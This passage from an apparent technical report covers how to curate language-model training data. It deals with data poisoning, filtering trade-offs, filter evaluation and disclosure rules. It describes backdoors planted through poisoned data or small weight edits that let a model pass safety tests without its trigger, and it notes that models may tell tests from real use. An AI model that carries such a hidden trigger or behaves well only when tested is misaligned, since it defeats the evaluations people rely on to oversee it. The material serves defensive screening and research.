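Testing the finished model can't replace screening its training data, because tests can miss harmful behavior that appears only with a trigger. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples containing a trigger, mixed with 100 ordinary refusals. The model gave harmful answers to 63.3% of the test requests with the trigger but only 4.2% without it, close to the original model's 1.8%. Training on refusals normally protects a model, but here it helped the model pass the safety test that lacked the trigger.

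Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in the Microsoft report *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Checking the data does not protect against a starting checkpoint that is already compromised. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor that required changes to fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units in a network. Leading AI agents could identify the unusual edits. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the company had not seen the technique in real use.

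Fine-tuning on clean data may not remove a backdoor either. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, cites studies in which backdoors in pretrained models survived later adaptation. The rewriting and trigger searches covered earlier can reduce the risk, but none is reliable enough to make it safe to use an unknown supplier.

### A procedure for purchased data

Suppose that a team wants to fine-tune an open model on 20,000 examples from a supplier. The following order puts the cheapest checks first.

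1. Download the model from its original developer and compare its hash with the published one. Ask the supplier who or what wrote each part of the dataset, and record a hash of the delivered files. As *Agents of Chaos* points out, such records improve transparency but don't establish that a model will behave safely.
2. If a model wrote the data, find out which one. Reject or regenerate the data if the generator shares a base with the team's model and nobody can vouch for how it was fine-tuned.
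3. Have a strong model grade every example against a written policy. People should then read everything it flags and a random sample of the rest. Specialists need to check that code is secure and professional advice is correct.
4. Run the original model on all the requests and read those it refuses. Score the remaining examples by gradient similarity, using the model that the team will train, and set aside the highest-scoring few per cent.
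5. Add a few hundred safety examples with reasoned answers, along with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
6. Fine-tune at a moderate learning rate with at least three random seeds, saving checkpoints along the way. Train a comparison model in the same way on trusted data for the same task. Otherwise the team can't tell whether a problem came from the purchased data or from fine-tuning in general.
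7. Test the checkpoints on harmful requests, harmless lookalikes, open-ended questions on unrelated subjects and the task itself. Decide beforehand how large a decline is acceptable. With 300 harmful requests, a compliance rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so beyond that number extra seeds are probably more informative than extra questions.
8. If refusals have weakened, remove more of the high-scoring examples or add safety data, then train again from the original checkpoint. Further training on the damaged model could leave a planted trigger or an unwanted trait in place.

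A model that passes may still contain a backdoor. If it will act as an agent, the team should run it in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions its task requires, and have a person approve any command that could do serious damage.

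## How much data to remove: scale against quality

Developers discard most web text because its quality is poor. Safety filters, which remove text that could make the model harmful, discard far less, so whether a developer has enough text left to train on depends largely on the quality filters. Readers can easily mistake evidence about one kind of filter for evidence about the other.

### The case for strict quality filtering

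*DataComp-LM* describes a public competition in which researchers start from the same 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text. They choose what to keep, then train models of set sizes with a fixed recipe, so differences in the scores come from the data. The organisers' dataset, DCLM-Baseline, keeps 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool. Simple rules and deduplication remove most of the text, and a fastText classifier then keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the remaining documents.

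Stricter thresholds produced better models. The organisers trained models with 7 billion weights on 138 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 22 tests, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. Models trained on the best 20% of documents scored 38.7, compared with 39.8 for the best 15% and 41.0 for the best 10%. The choice of examples used to teach the classifier what good text looks like mattered even more. The best classifier learned from answers to instructions and popular Reddit explanations, while one that learned from Wikipedia led to a score of 35.7.

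The organisers then trained a model of the same size on 2.6 trillion tokens, adding some code and mathematics. It scored 63.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66.2%, but took 6.6 times as much computation to train.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, reported similar gains from selecting educational pages. They had a large model rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. Keeping pages that scored at least 3 cut their FineWeb corpus from 15 trillion tokens to the 1.3 trillion of FineWeb-Edu. For each corpus, they trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 350 billion tokens. The filter raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 would keep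 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

Removing more text did not always help. Penedo and colleagues removed near-duplicates across all 96 of their Common Crawl archives, starting with the newest. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones, because a page was kept only if no later archive held a near-copy. In one archive from 2013, the remaining tenth contained more adverts and lists of keywords than the text they had removed, and a model trained on it performed worse than one trained on the removed text. They then deduplicated each archive separately, which kept 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion.

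Quality filtering also changed how well the models predicted some kinds of writing. The FineWeb model predicted tweets in African American English better than the FineWeb-Edu model did. It also did better on posts from 4chan and other forums known for abuse. The educational filter was not designed to remove either kind of writing.

### Why quality classifiers help

Many quality classifiers, like the one for GPT-3, learn to distinguish a small trusted set of documents from ordinary web pages. It might seem that the selected pages must resemble the trusted set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is not necessarily so. For a document x, an ideal classifier of this kind gives the score

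s(x) = p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_web(x)),

where the two terms are the probabilities of finding x in the trusted set and on the web. A page can therefore score highly because it is unusual for the web, even if it is not typical of the trusted set.

In one study, researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on pages from a large web corpus, selected with increasingly strict filters based on different trusted sets of text. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on school science questions. But for all but one of the trusted sets, the models' loss on the set itself fell at first and then rose. For two of the sets, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on the whole corpus. Training on the selected web pages could also give better test results than training on the trusted set.

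The classifiers seem to help mainly by excluding bad text. Developers should therefore check whether a corpus selected by a classifier resembles textbooks before saying that it does. The experiments left enough text to train on without repetition, so they didn't test what happens when a strict filter leaves so little that text must be repeated.

### When computing or text runs out

Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about

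C = 6ND

arithmetic operations. A developer with a fixed amount of computing can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Prediction loss roughly follows

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and researchers estimate the other constants from experiments. Increasing only N or only D brings diminishing returns. The best balance is about 20 tokens per weight, a rule that comes from experiments with a model called Chinchilla. Developers often train well beyond this, because a smaller model costs less to run once people start using it.

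Training is compute-limited when the developer has more good text than their compute allows them to use. By the rule of 20 tokens per weight, a model with 7 billion weights needs 140 billion tokens, and DCLM-Baseline has 27 times as many. Strict filtering then has little downside, because the model would never have trained on most of the discarded text.

Training is data-limited when the developer has enough compute to process more text than remains after filtering. The developer must then repeat the good text or admit worse text. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), web data grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially, so data limits should affect more developers over time. These limits are already severe for many languages other than English and for subjects such as medicine.

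### What repeated text is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion weights to measure the value of repetition. One model made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and another of the same size made a single pass over 178 billion. The first ended with a loss only 0.5% higher. The researchers estimate that U different tokens, each repeated R times after the first pass, are worth about

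D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

fresh tokens. By this formula, four passes are worth 3.7 passes over fresh text, and 16 passes are worth 10.5. No number of passes can be worth more than 16.

The common rule that four passes are nearly as good as fresh text comes from this study. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth*, found that the limit depends on the model and the corpus. In their experiments, the loss caused by repetition grew almost in proportion to

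z = (R_p − 1)N / U,

where R_p is the total number of passes. Doubling the size of the model therefore costs about as much as doubling the number of extra passes. On a fixed corpus, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. Too much repetition can also do actual harm, which the earlier formula doesn't allow for. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss.

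Repeating fewer documents more times raised the loss even when the total number of repeated tokens stayed the same. A developer who trains a model on the best pages many times and the others once should test whether the gain in quality outweighs the increase in loss.

Muennighoff and colleagues also looked for alternatives to repeating data. Adding code could help as much as doubling the amount of text, even on tests of ordinary language. Quality filtering helped mainly when the original dataset was noisy.

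### When keeping more text wins

The right amount of filtering depends on how long a developer will train. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using models that match images to captions. They compared a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs with the 10% whose captions best matched their images. After training on 128 million examples, including repeats, the model trained on the filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher across 18 tests. After about 450 million examples, the model trained on the whole pool scored higher. By then, training had used each filtered pair about 35 times and each pair in the whole pool three or four times.

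Intermediate filters followed the same pattern. Keeping the top 10–20% of pairs worked best with the least training, but keeping 40% did better with the most training. These models learn by comparing many pairs with one another, so the ranking of filters may change at quite a different point for language models.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked whether developers will eventually need a quality filter at all. They took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the *DataComp-LM* pool and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion weights on them, sometimes for more than 100 passes. On the smallest sample, they compared unfiltered text with the output of five filters.

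| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
| Limit on repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb rules, which combine these and others | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% |

With little compute, unfiltered text produced the worst models. But after enough training, models with at least 330 million weights did better when trained on unfiltered text than on text from any of the five filters. The smallest model never did better with unfiltered text. The DCLM-Baseline filter left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, which might have made the comparison unfair, but unfiltered text still produced better models when the researchers repeated the test with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens.

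The amount of training needed for unfiltered text to overtake text filtered with the RefinedWeb rules rose steeply with the size of the sample. A model with 1 billion weights needed about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes.

By contrast, heavy filtering seems to have helped the larger of two models in a Portuguese experiment. In *Curió-Edu 7B*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) took models trained mainly on English and trained them further on Portuguese. The model with 7 billion weights averaged 37.6 on tests after two passes over 10 billion tokens of educational and scientific text, but only 34.6 after one pass over 100 billion tokens without that filter. The model with 1.1 billion weights did slightly better with the larger corpus, averaging 14.4 compared with 13.7.

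In that experiment the larger model gained more from filtering, whereas Mohri and colleagues found that larger models coped better with unfiltered text. However, the "unfiltered" Portuguese corpus had already been cleaned and deduplicated, and the 7-billion-weight model made only one pass over it, or about 14 tokens per weight. Longer training might have changed the result. The experiment is good evidence for strict filtering when compute is limited, but it doesn't test the data-limited case that Mohri and colleagues studied.

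### How far away is the crossover?

Mohri and colleagues used their results to estimate how much training compute unfiltered text would need to beat text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules on the full 240-trillion-token pool. They got about 10³⁰ operations whether they assumed 600 tokens per weight or four passes over the pool. The formula C = 6ND relates this compute (C) to the number of weights (N) and training tokens (D).

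| Assumption | Weights | Tokens processed | Passes over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens per weight | about 17 trillion | about 10,000 trillion | about 42 |
| Four passes | about 170 trillion | 960 trillion | 4 |

The two estimates give similar amounts of computing but describe very different models. The second model is trained on only about six tokens per weight, far below the usual 20. Both estimates extrapolate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large, so the computing figure of 10³⁰ is a rough guess.

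The researchers put the largest current pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the crossover would take about 2,000 times as much computing. Their figure comes from a 2025 document, and the largest runs may have grown since, but the crossover would take 200 times as much computing as even a run ten times that size. They also cite a forecast of 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which is a tenth of the amount required.

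For now, removing all quality filters would probably make a leading model worse. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that the best filtering threshold loosens gradually as computing power grows faster than the supply of text. A developer should therefore choose the threshold for the planned training run, since the one that worked best in a short trial may be too strict for a long run.

### Harmless junk and harmful knowledge

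Mohri and colleagues measured prediction loss on three collections of text and scores on three question-answering tests. They did not measure toxic output, stereotypes or dangerous knowledge, and they gave their models no safety training. Their conclusion that "the best data filter is no data filter" applies only to general ability.

They also added two kinds of junk to the corpus, random strings of letters and extra web pages with the words in random order. Large models performed well despite both, and often did better with the shuffled pages than without them, since even a shuffled page shows which words tend to occur together. The researchers suggest that a large model can process junk separately from useful text.

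False information is different, because a false sentence can look just like a true one. In a simple mathematical model, Mohri and colleagues calculate how much a filter lowers the loss on a question with one right answer:

improvement = −ln[P + (1 − P)w / c].

Here P is the share of the relevant text that supports the right answer, and w and c are the shares of wrong and correct text that the filter keeps. If a filter is twice as likely to keep correct text as wrong text, the improvement is 0.29 when half of the relevant text is wrong, but only 0.025 when 5% is wrong. A filter that keeps a larger share of the wrong text than of the correct text makes the model worse.

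The researchers looked for Common Crawl pages relevant to exam questions in four subjects. Pages supporting the right answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one, so a filter has little to correct. The ratio may be much less favourable for rumours about living people or disputed events.

This reasoning does not apply to safety filtering. The formula counts accurate instructions for making a weapon as correct text, so removing them can only lower the score. A model that can learn something useful from shuffled web pages is also likely to learn well from a clear technical paper. As models grow, quality filters may therefore become less necessary and safety filters more important. The poisoning experiments also showed that adding clean text does not reliably dilute the effect of planted documents. The case for filtering toxic text is less simple, since some exposure to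 it made models easier to control later.

A strict quality filter doesn't replace a safety filter either. *DataComp-LM* compares its main 7-billion-weight model with three other base models of similar size. Its model continued prompts with toxic text 7% of the time, compared with 9% for each of the others, and had similar bias scores. But it identified toxic comments correctly only 53% of the time, while the others scored 56–74%. The models differed in more than their data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the filter, but they give a buyer good reason not to accept "high-quality data" as evidence of safety.

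### Do larger scrapes contain more hate?

Loosening a quality filter can also let in more abuse. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared two public datasets of images and captions from Common Crawl, one with 400 million pairs and one with about 2 billion. They ran 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger through a classifier for hateful, targeted and aggressive language. The share it flagged was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset.

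Hateful language alone appeared in about 0.6% of captions in the smaller dataset and 0.7% in the larger. The larger dataset has almost six times as many captions, so these rates imply a rise from about 2.4 million hateful captions to 16 million. Removing image-caption pairs with sexually explicit images did not solve the problem, because a harmless-looking image can have a hateful caption.

Size may not be the cause of the increase. The larger dataset's creators also lowered the minimum similarity score between images and captions from 0.30 to 0.28, which let in captions that matched their images less closely. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the increase. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare large and small datasets built with the same threshold. The results also depend on one classifier, which can make the same kinds of mistakes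 as other toxicity filters.

A companion paper, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), tested image models trained on the two datasets. It measured how strongly each model associated photographs of faces with labels such as "human being" and "criminal". Among models of the same design, training on the larger dataset doubled the tendency to associate Black women's faces with "criminal" and multiplied it by five for Black men's.

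Later results were mixed. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a study of 14 such models. The bigger dataset raised the probability of labelling Black and Latino men as criminals by 65% and 69% respectively in some large models, but lowered it in some smaller ones. More data does not automatically average out bias, but these studies can't show how much of the change came from hateful captions. They also concern image models, and nobody has established that the same pattern holds for text.

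### A worked token budget

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 1 trillion weights. The rule of 20 tokens per weight calls for 20 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion, so four passes over it would provide 15.2 trillion. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, these are as useful as about 14.1 trillion fresh tokens.

Now suppose that the developer adds a safety filter. The blocklist for biological weapons that O'Brien and colleagues used removed 8.42% of the documents in their pretraining data. If it flagged the same share of this corpus, and if all documents were equally long, it would remove

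0.0842 × 3.8 trillion ≈ 0.32 trillion tokens.

| Filtering | Different tokens | Tokens in four passes | Passes needed for 20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 3.80 trillion | 15.2 trillion | 5.3 |
| Quality and safety | 3.48 trillion | 13.9 trillion | 5.7 |

Quality filtering and deduplication had already removed 236 trillion tokens, more than 700 times as much as the safety filter removed. The developer can make up for the safety filter with less than half an extra pass over the data. Even without that filter, the developer would be 4.8 trillion tokens short after four passes, so the shortage comes mainly from quality filtering.

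Assuming that flagged documents are the same length as the others probably makes the estimate of how much data the safety filter removes too low, because long documents are more likely to contain enough blocklist terms to trigger it. If flagged documents were twice as long as the others, the filter would remove about 0.59 trillion tokens. An educational corpus may also contain more biology than an ordinary one.

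This filter covers only one subject. Five equally crude filters with no overlap would remove 42% of the documents, or 1.6 trillion tokens, which is no longer a small loss. More precise filters become more valuable as the number of subjects grows.

The token count also doesn't show which subjects lose the most text. Removing 0.32 trillion tokens spread evenly across the web might have little effect, but this filter takes much of its text from biology and medicine, so a developer should measure the remaining text and the model's performance in those subjects separately. Developers should take the same care with small languages. Muennighoff and colleagues note that Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian each have only about 100 million tokens after filtering in one public dataset, so a developer working in any of them starts out short of data.

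One way to replace the lost text is to loosen the quality filter slightly. DCLM-Baseline keeps the best 10% of documents at its last step. Keeping the best 10.9% and then applying the safety filter would give the same number of tokens as before. In the *DataComp-LM* tests, going from 10% to 15% lowered the average score by 1.2 points, so this change might lower it by about 0.2 points if the decline is steady. That is a small loss for removing the dangerous text, and the extra variety might even help when training data is limited.

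The order of the filters affects how much computation they require. The *DataComp-LM* pool has about 200 billion documents, while DCLM-Baseline has about 3 billion. Running a compute-intensive safety classifier after the quality filter therefore cuts the number of documents it has to check by a factor of more than 60. But the classifier will not have checked the documents that the quality filter rejected, so a developer who later loosens the quality threshold has to run the classifier on every document that comes back.

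## Checking and documenting that curation worked

Measuring how much text a filter removed doesn't show whether it made the model safer. Good behaviour in the finished model doesn't show that the filter worked either. For example, Reflection reports that its Beam model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Beam had dedicated safety training as well as filtered data, so these figures don't show whether the filter contributed.

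### Training a matched model

To isolate a filter's effect, a developer needs a second model that differs only in having trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered and unfiltered models the same design and the same number of training tokens. Removing biology papers also lowers the share of science in a corpus, so a filtered model might do worse on weapons questions just because it was trained on less science. To address this in the annealing data for their weaker filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved.

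Each of their models took about five days to train on 128 processors. For a leading model, training a second full-size version for comparison would cost far too much, and the best substitute is probably a series of pairs of smaller models. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of several sizes at several levels of filtering, which reveals trends that a single pair can't.

A single pair can also differ by chance. If scores vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of s, and the developer trains n models on each corpus, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

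s √(2/n).

In Yahia and colleagues' stereotype tests, the standard deviation between models trained on the same corpus (s) was 1.21 points. A 2-point difference between corpora would stand out if the standard error of that difference were 1 point, which takes n = 2s², or about three models per corpus. O'Brien and colleagues had only one unfiltered model, but this matters less because the differences they found were large.

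A developer then needs to test both sets of models on the removed ability and on harmless abilities close to it. O'Brien and colleagues tested the harmless abilities with the high-school and college biology questions in MMLU, and they measured general knowledge with 53 of its 57 subjects. They left virology and medical genetics out of both scores because those subjects overlap with the knowledge they wanted to remove. This choice is reasonable, but neither score would show damage to knowledge of ordinary medical virology, where such a filter is most likely to do harm. A developer should report results for such borderline subjects separately.

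Claims about open-weight models also require tests after further training. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attack took 17 hours on two processors, so the computing required is a poor reason to skip it. They ran it four times on each model, using two forms of fine-tuning. But *DETER* cautions that such results depend critically on the attack's strength, and O'Brien and colleagues expected other attacks to extract more from their models. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested two of the models and found that the filtered one's advantage could vanish or reverse under different conditions. Their runs lasted only 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original study, so they don't prove that filtering gives no protection. Still, a developer should claim resistance only to the attacks it has tried.

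### When a model can guess the answers

WMDP-Bio, the main test in *Deep Ignorance*, has 1,273 questions with four options each. Guessing at random scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A model could learn to do this from any multiple-choice exam, so a high score doesn't necessarily reflect knowledge of biology.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore built two stricter versions. To make one of them, they gave three other language models the answer options without the questions. These models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three chose correctly on 405 questions. Independent guessing would have produced about 20 such questions, or one in 64. Removing the 405 left 868 questions. The table shows how this changed the scores.

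| Questions | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 guessable ones | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |

The full test overestimates the filtered models' knowledge, because they still answer about half of the guessable questions correctly. The two filters also rank differently on the full test and the stricter version, although the gaps between them are too small to mean much. On the stricter version, the unfiltered model and the strongly filtered one differ by 8.5 points, which is more than three standard errors.

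The stricter version probably throws out some good questions too. A model can sometimes use its knowledge of biology to pick the one true statement among four options without seeing the question.

For the other version, the model never sees the options together. The software scores each answer a, made up of k tokens, by its average log probability after the question:

score(a) = (1/k) log p(a | question).

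The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by k keeps long answers from scoring lower simply because they contain more tokens. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make sense only with all the options visible, such as those with "all of the above", which left 1,076.

Poor scores can also mislead, because a filter might remove biology exam papers and leave the model less practised at multiple-choice tests. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned two of the models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Scores on the 868 questions rose by about 2 points for both models, but the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points, so lack of practice doesn't explain the filtered model's lower score.

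Even a well-built exam tests only facts, while O'Brien and colleagues point out that helping with a real biological threat may also require working with images and using tools. More capable models are also harder to test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

### Why a clean score can't rule out a backdoor

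Suppose that a buyer thinks there is a probability p that a model contains a backdoor. Let a be the chance that a backdoored model passes a given test and b the chance that a clean model does. After a pass, the probability of a backdoor is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

A backdoored model that behaves normally without its trigger passes ordinary tests about as often as a clean model does, so a pass gives the buyer little or no evidence about whether the model is backdoored. Running a thousand more tests of the same kind won't help. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models, for example, did about as well as a clean model on tests of general ability.

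A test for backdoors is informative only if backdoored models are more likely than clean ones to fail it. Suppose a search for triggers finds half of all backdoors and never raises a false alarm. If a model passes, the estimated probability that it has a backdoor would fall from 1% to about 0.5%. A real search would lower the probability by less, because even the best method in Hughes and colleagues' trials could find a trigger only if it was on the method's list of candidates. A developer can honestly report where the data came from and which searches it ran, but not that a model is free of backdoors.

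### What developers disclose

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues drew on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others, and found that leading developers gave no precise details of their filtering. This was still broadly true of large commercial developers in December 2026.

OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in 2025, at least lists biosecurity as a target, but it doesn't give enough detail to show how much biology was left out of the training data. Anthropic's published filtering experiment didn't describe the training data of any released Claude model. Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version without the safety measures is unusually useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of changes to pretraining, because the measures also changed the reinforcement-learning tasks.

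Reflection's November 2026 report on Beam describes quality filtering in detail. The English web text shrank from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion after near-duplicate removal, 14.9 trillion after simple rules and 6.7 trillion after a classifier. The report covers safety filtering in only one paragraph, which gives no amounts, thresholds or error rates.

Beam's filters didn't target individual harms, although a reader could easily assume that "safety filtering" covers weapons. Unsurprisingly, then, Beam evidently retains a great deal of knowledge about practical virology. It scored 52% on the text questions of a test where human experts scored 21.1%. The company rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", but under its framework this means that Beam adds little to the risk from comparable open-weight models, and the rating doesn't measure what the filters removed.

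Broader surveys also find little openness about data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data is among the most opaque areas. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the organisers made several criteria stricter and added companies they hadn't assessed before.

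### Laws and guidance in December 2026

| Measure | Status | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| EU summary of training content | Mandatory, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Disclosure |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary route to meeting mandatory duties | Disclosure and copyright, plus security for the most capable models |
| EU data rules for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Data quality and bias |
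| California's AB 2013 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Disclosure |
| US and allied data-security guidance | Advisory, published May 2025 | Security |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Voluntary, published 2025 | Security |

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission released the official template on 24 July 2025 (WilmerHale, *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data*, 2025). The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, and providers must publish the summary by the time a model goes on the EU market (Slaughter and May, *Just in time*). The EU's AI Office could not enforce the requirement until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement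 Phase Begins*, 2026).

A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, did not change those dates, but it postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. These rules include the Act's most direct requirement to examine training data for bias. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content. The ban applies to what a system does rather than to its training data, but it gives developers of image generators another reason to check that data.

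Providers can meet their duties by signing the code of practice or by other means. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Providers of models that pose systemic risk received extra questions.

So far the public summaries have been of limited use to anyone judging a filter. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found none from the leading developers, while the small Swiss team behind the open model Apertus earned top marks. By August many more had appeared. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from a research group in Dublin, gives most of them a C for transparency. The grades are the group's own and have no legal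 force, but its examples are easy to check:

- None of the summaries lists the specific websites that the provider crawled, and most name Common Crawl without identifying the archive.
- Microsoft writes that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.
- Google covers whole families of models in one document. Anthropic publishes separate summaries, but some of their wording is vague.
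- xAI's section on illegal content doesn't mention child sexual abuse material.

OpenAI told Axios that it was publishing summaries (*Europe's AI Act gets real*, 2026). AIAL found one for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The template's section on removal also concerns illegal content, and most virology papers are legal. A provider could therefore complete the section properly without mentioning a filter for dual-use knowledge.

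#### The United States and its allies

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. The law requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including whether they cleaned or modified it and why, but they don't have to report whether the cleaning worked.

The security guidance is more practical but isn't binding. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. It describes poisoned data as a major risk and recommends tracking where data came from and using hashes and digital signatures to detect tampering. Developers can use the terms in NIST's taxonomy to specify which attacks a test covered, but the taxonomy is not a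 certification scheme for models or datasets.

None of these measures requires a developer to train a matched model or publish a filter's error rates, so legal compliance is weak evidence that curation worked.

### A record for each dataset

A useful record lets a reader trace each claim back to a measurement. It should cover:

1. **Sources.** The exact crawl archives, dates and file hashes, and which model wrote any synthetic text.
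2. **Filters.** The purpose, version and threshold of each filter, in the order they ran, with the documents and tokens that entered and left.
3. **Errors.** Estimated precision and recall, how the developer chose the test documents, who judged them, and the results by language and by group from an audit of the removed text.
4. **Replacements.** Any text that the developer added, rewrote or repeated to make up for what it removed.
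5. **Effects.** Scores for matched models on the removed ability and nearby harmless ones, with the chance level, the margin of error and the number of training runs.
6. **Further training.** The attacks tried, the amount of data used and the score at each stage, including any attack that succeeded.
7. **Poisoning.** The checks on origin and searches for triggers, and what each would have missed.

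Publishing all of this could help people evade the filters. Graf and colleagues ran Olmo 3's public filters to estimate how much planted text would survive, and an attacker could use the same software to test text before planting it. For dangerous knowledge, the main worry is publishing the collection of removed documents, so O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code but not the documents it removed.

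Keeping a filter secret also makes its faults harder for outsiders to find. Dodge and colleagues could show how the C4 blocklist affected harmless pages because the list was public. An attacker gains little from a list of slurs, so a developer should normally publish one in full. For poisoning detectors and weapons filters, the developer can publish the purpose, the amount of text removed, error rates and test results, and give outside auditors the thresholds and samples of removed text in confidence. If it also publishes a hash of the confidential record when it releases the model, the auditors can later confirm that nobody has changed the record.
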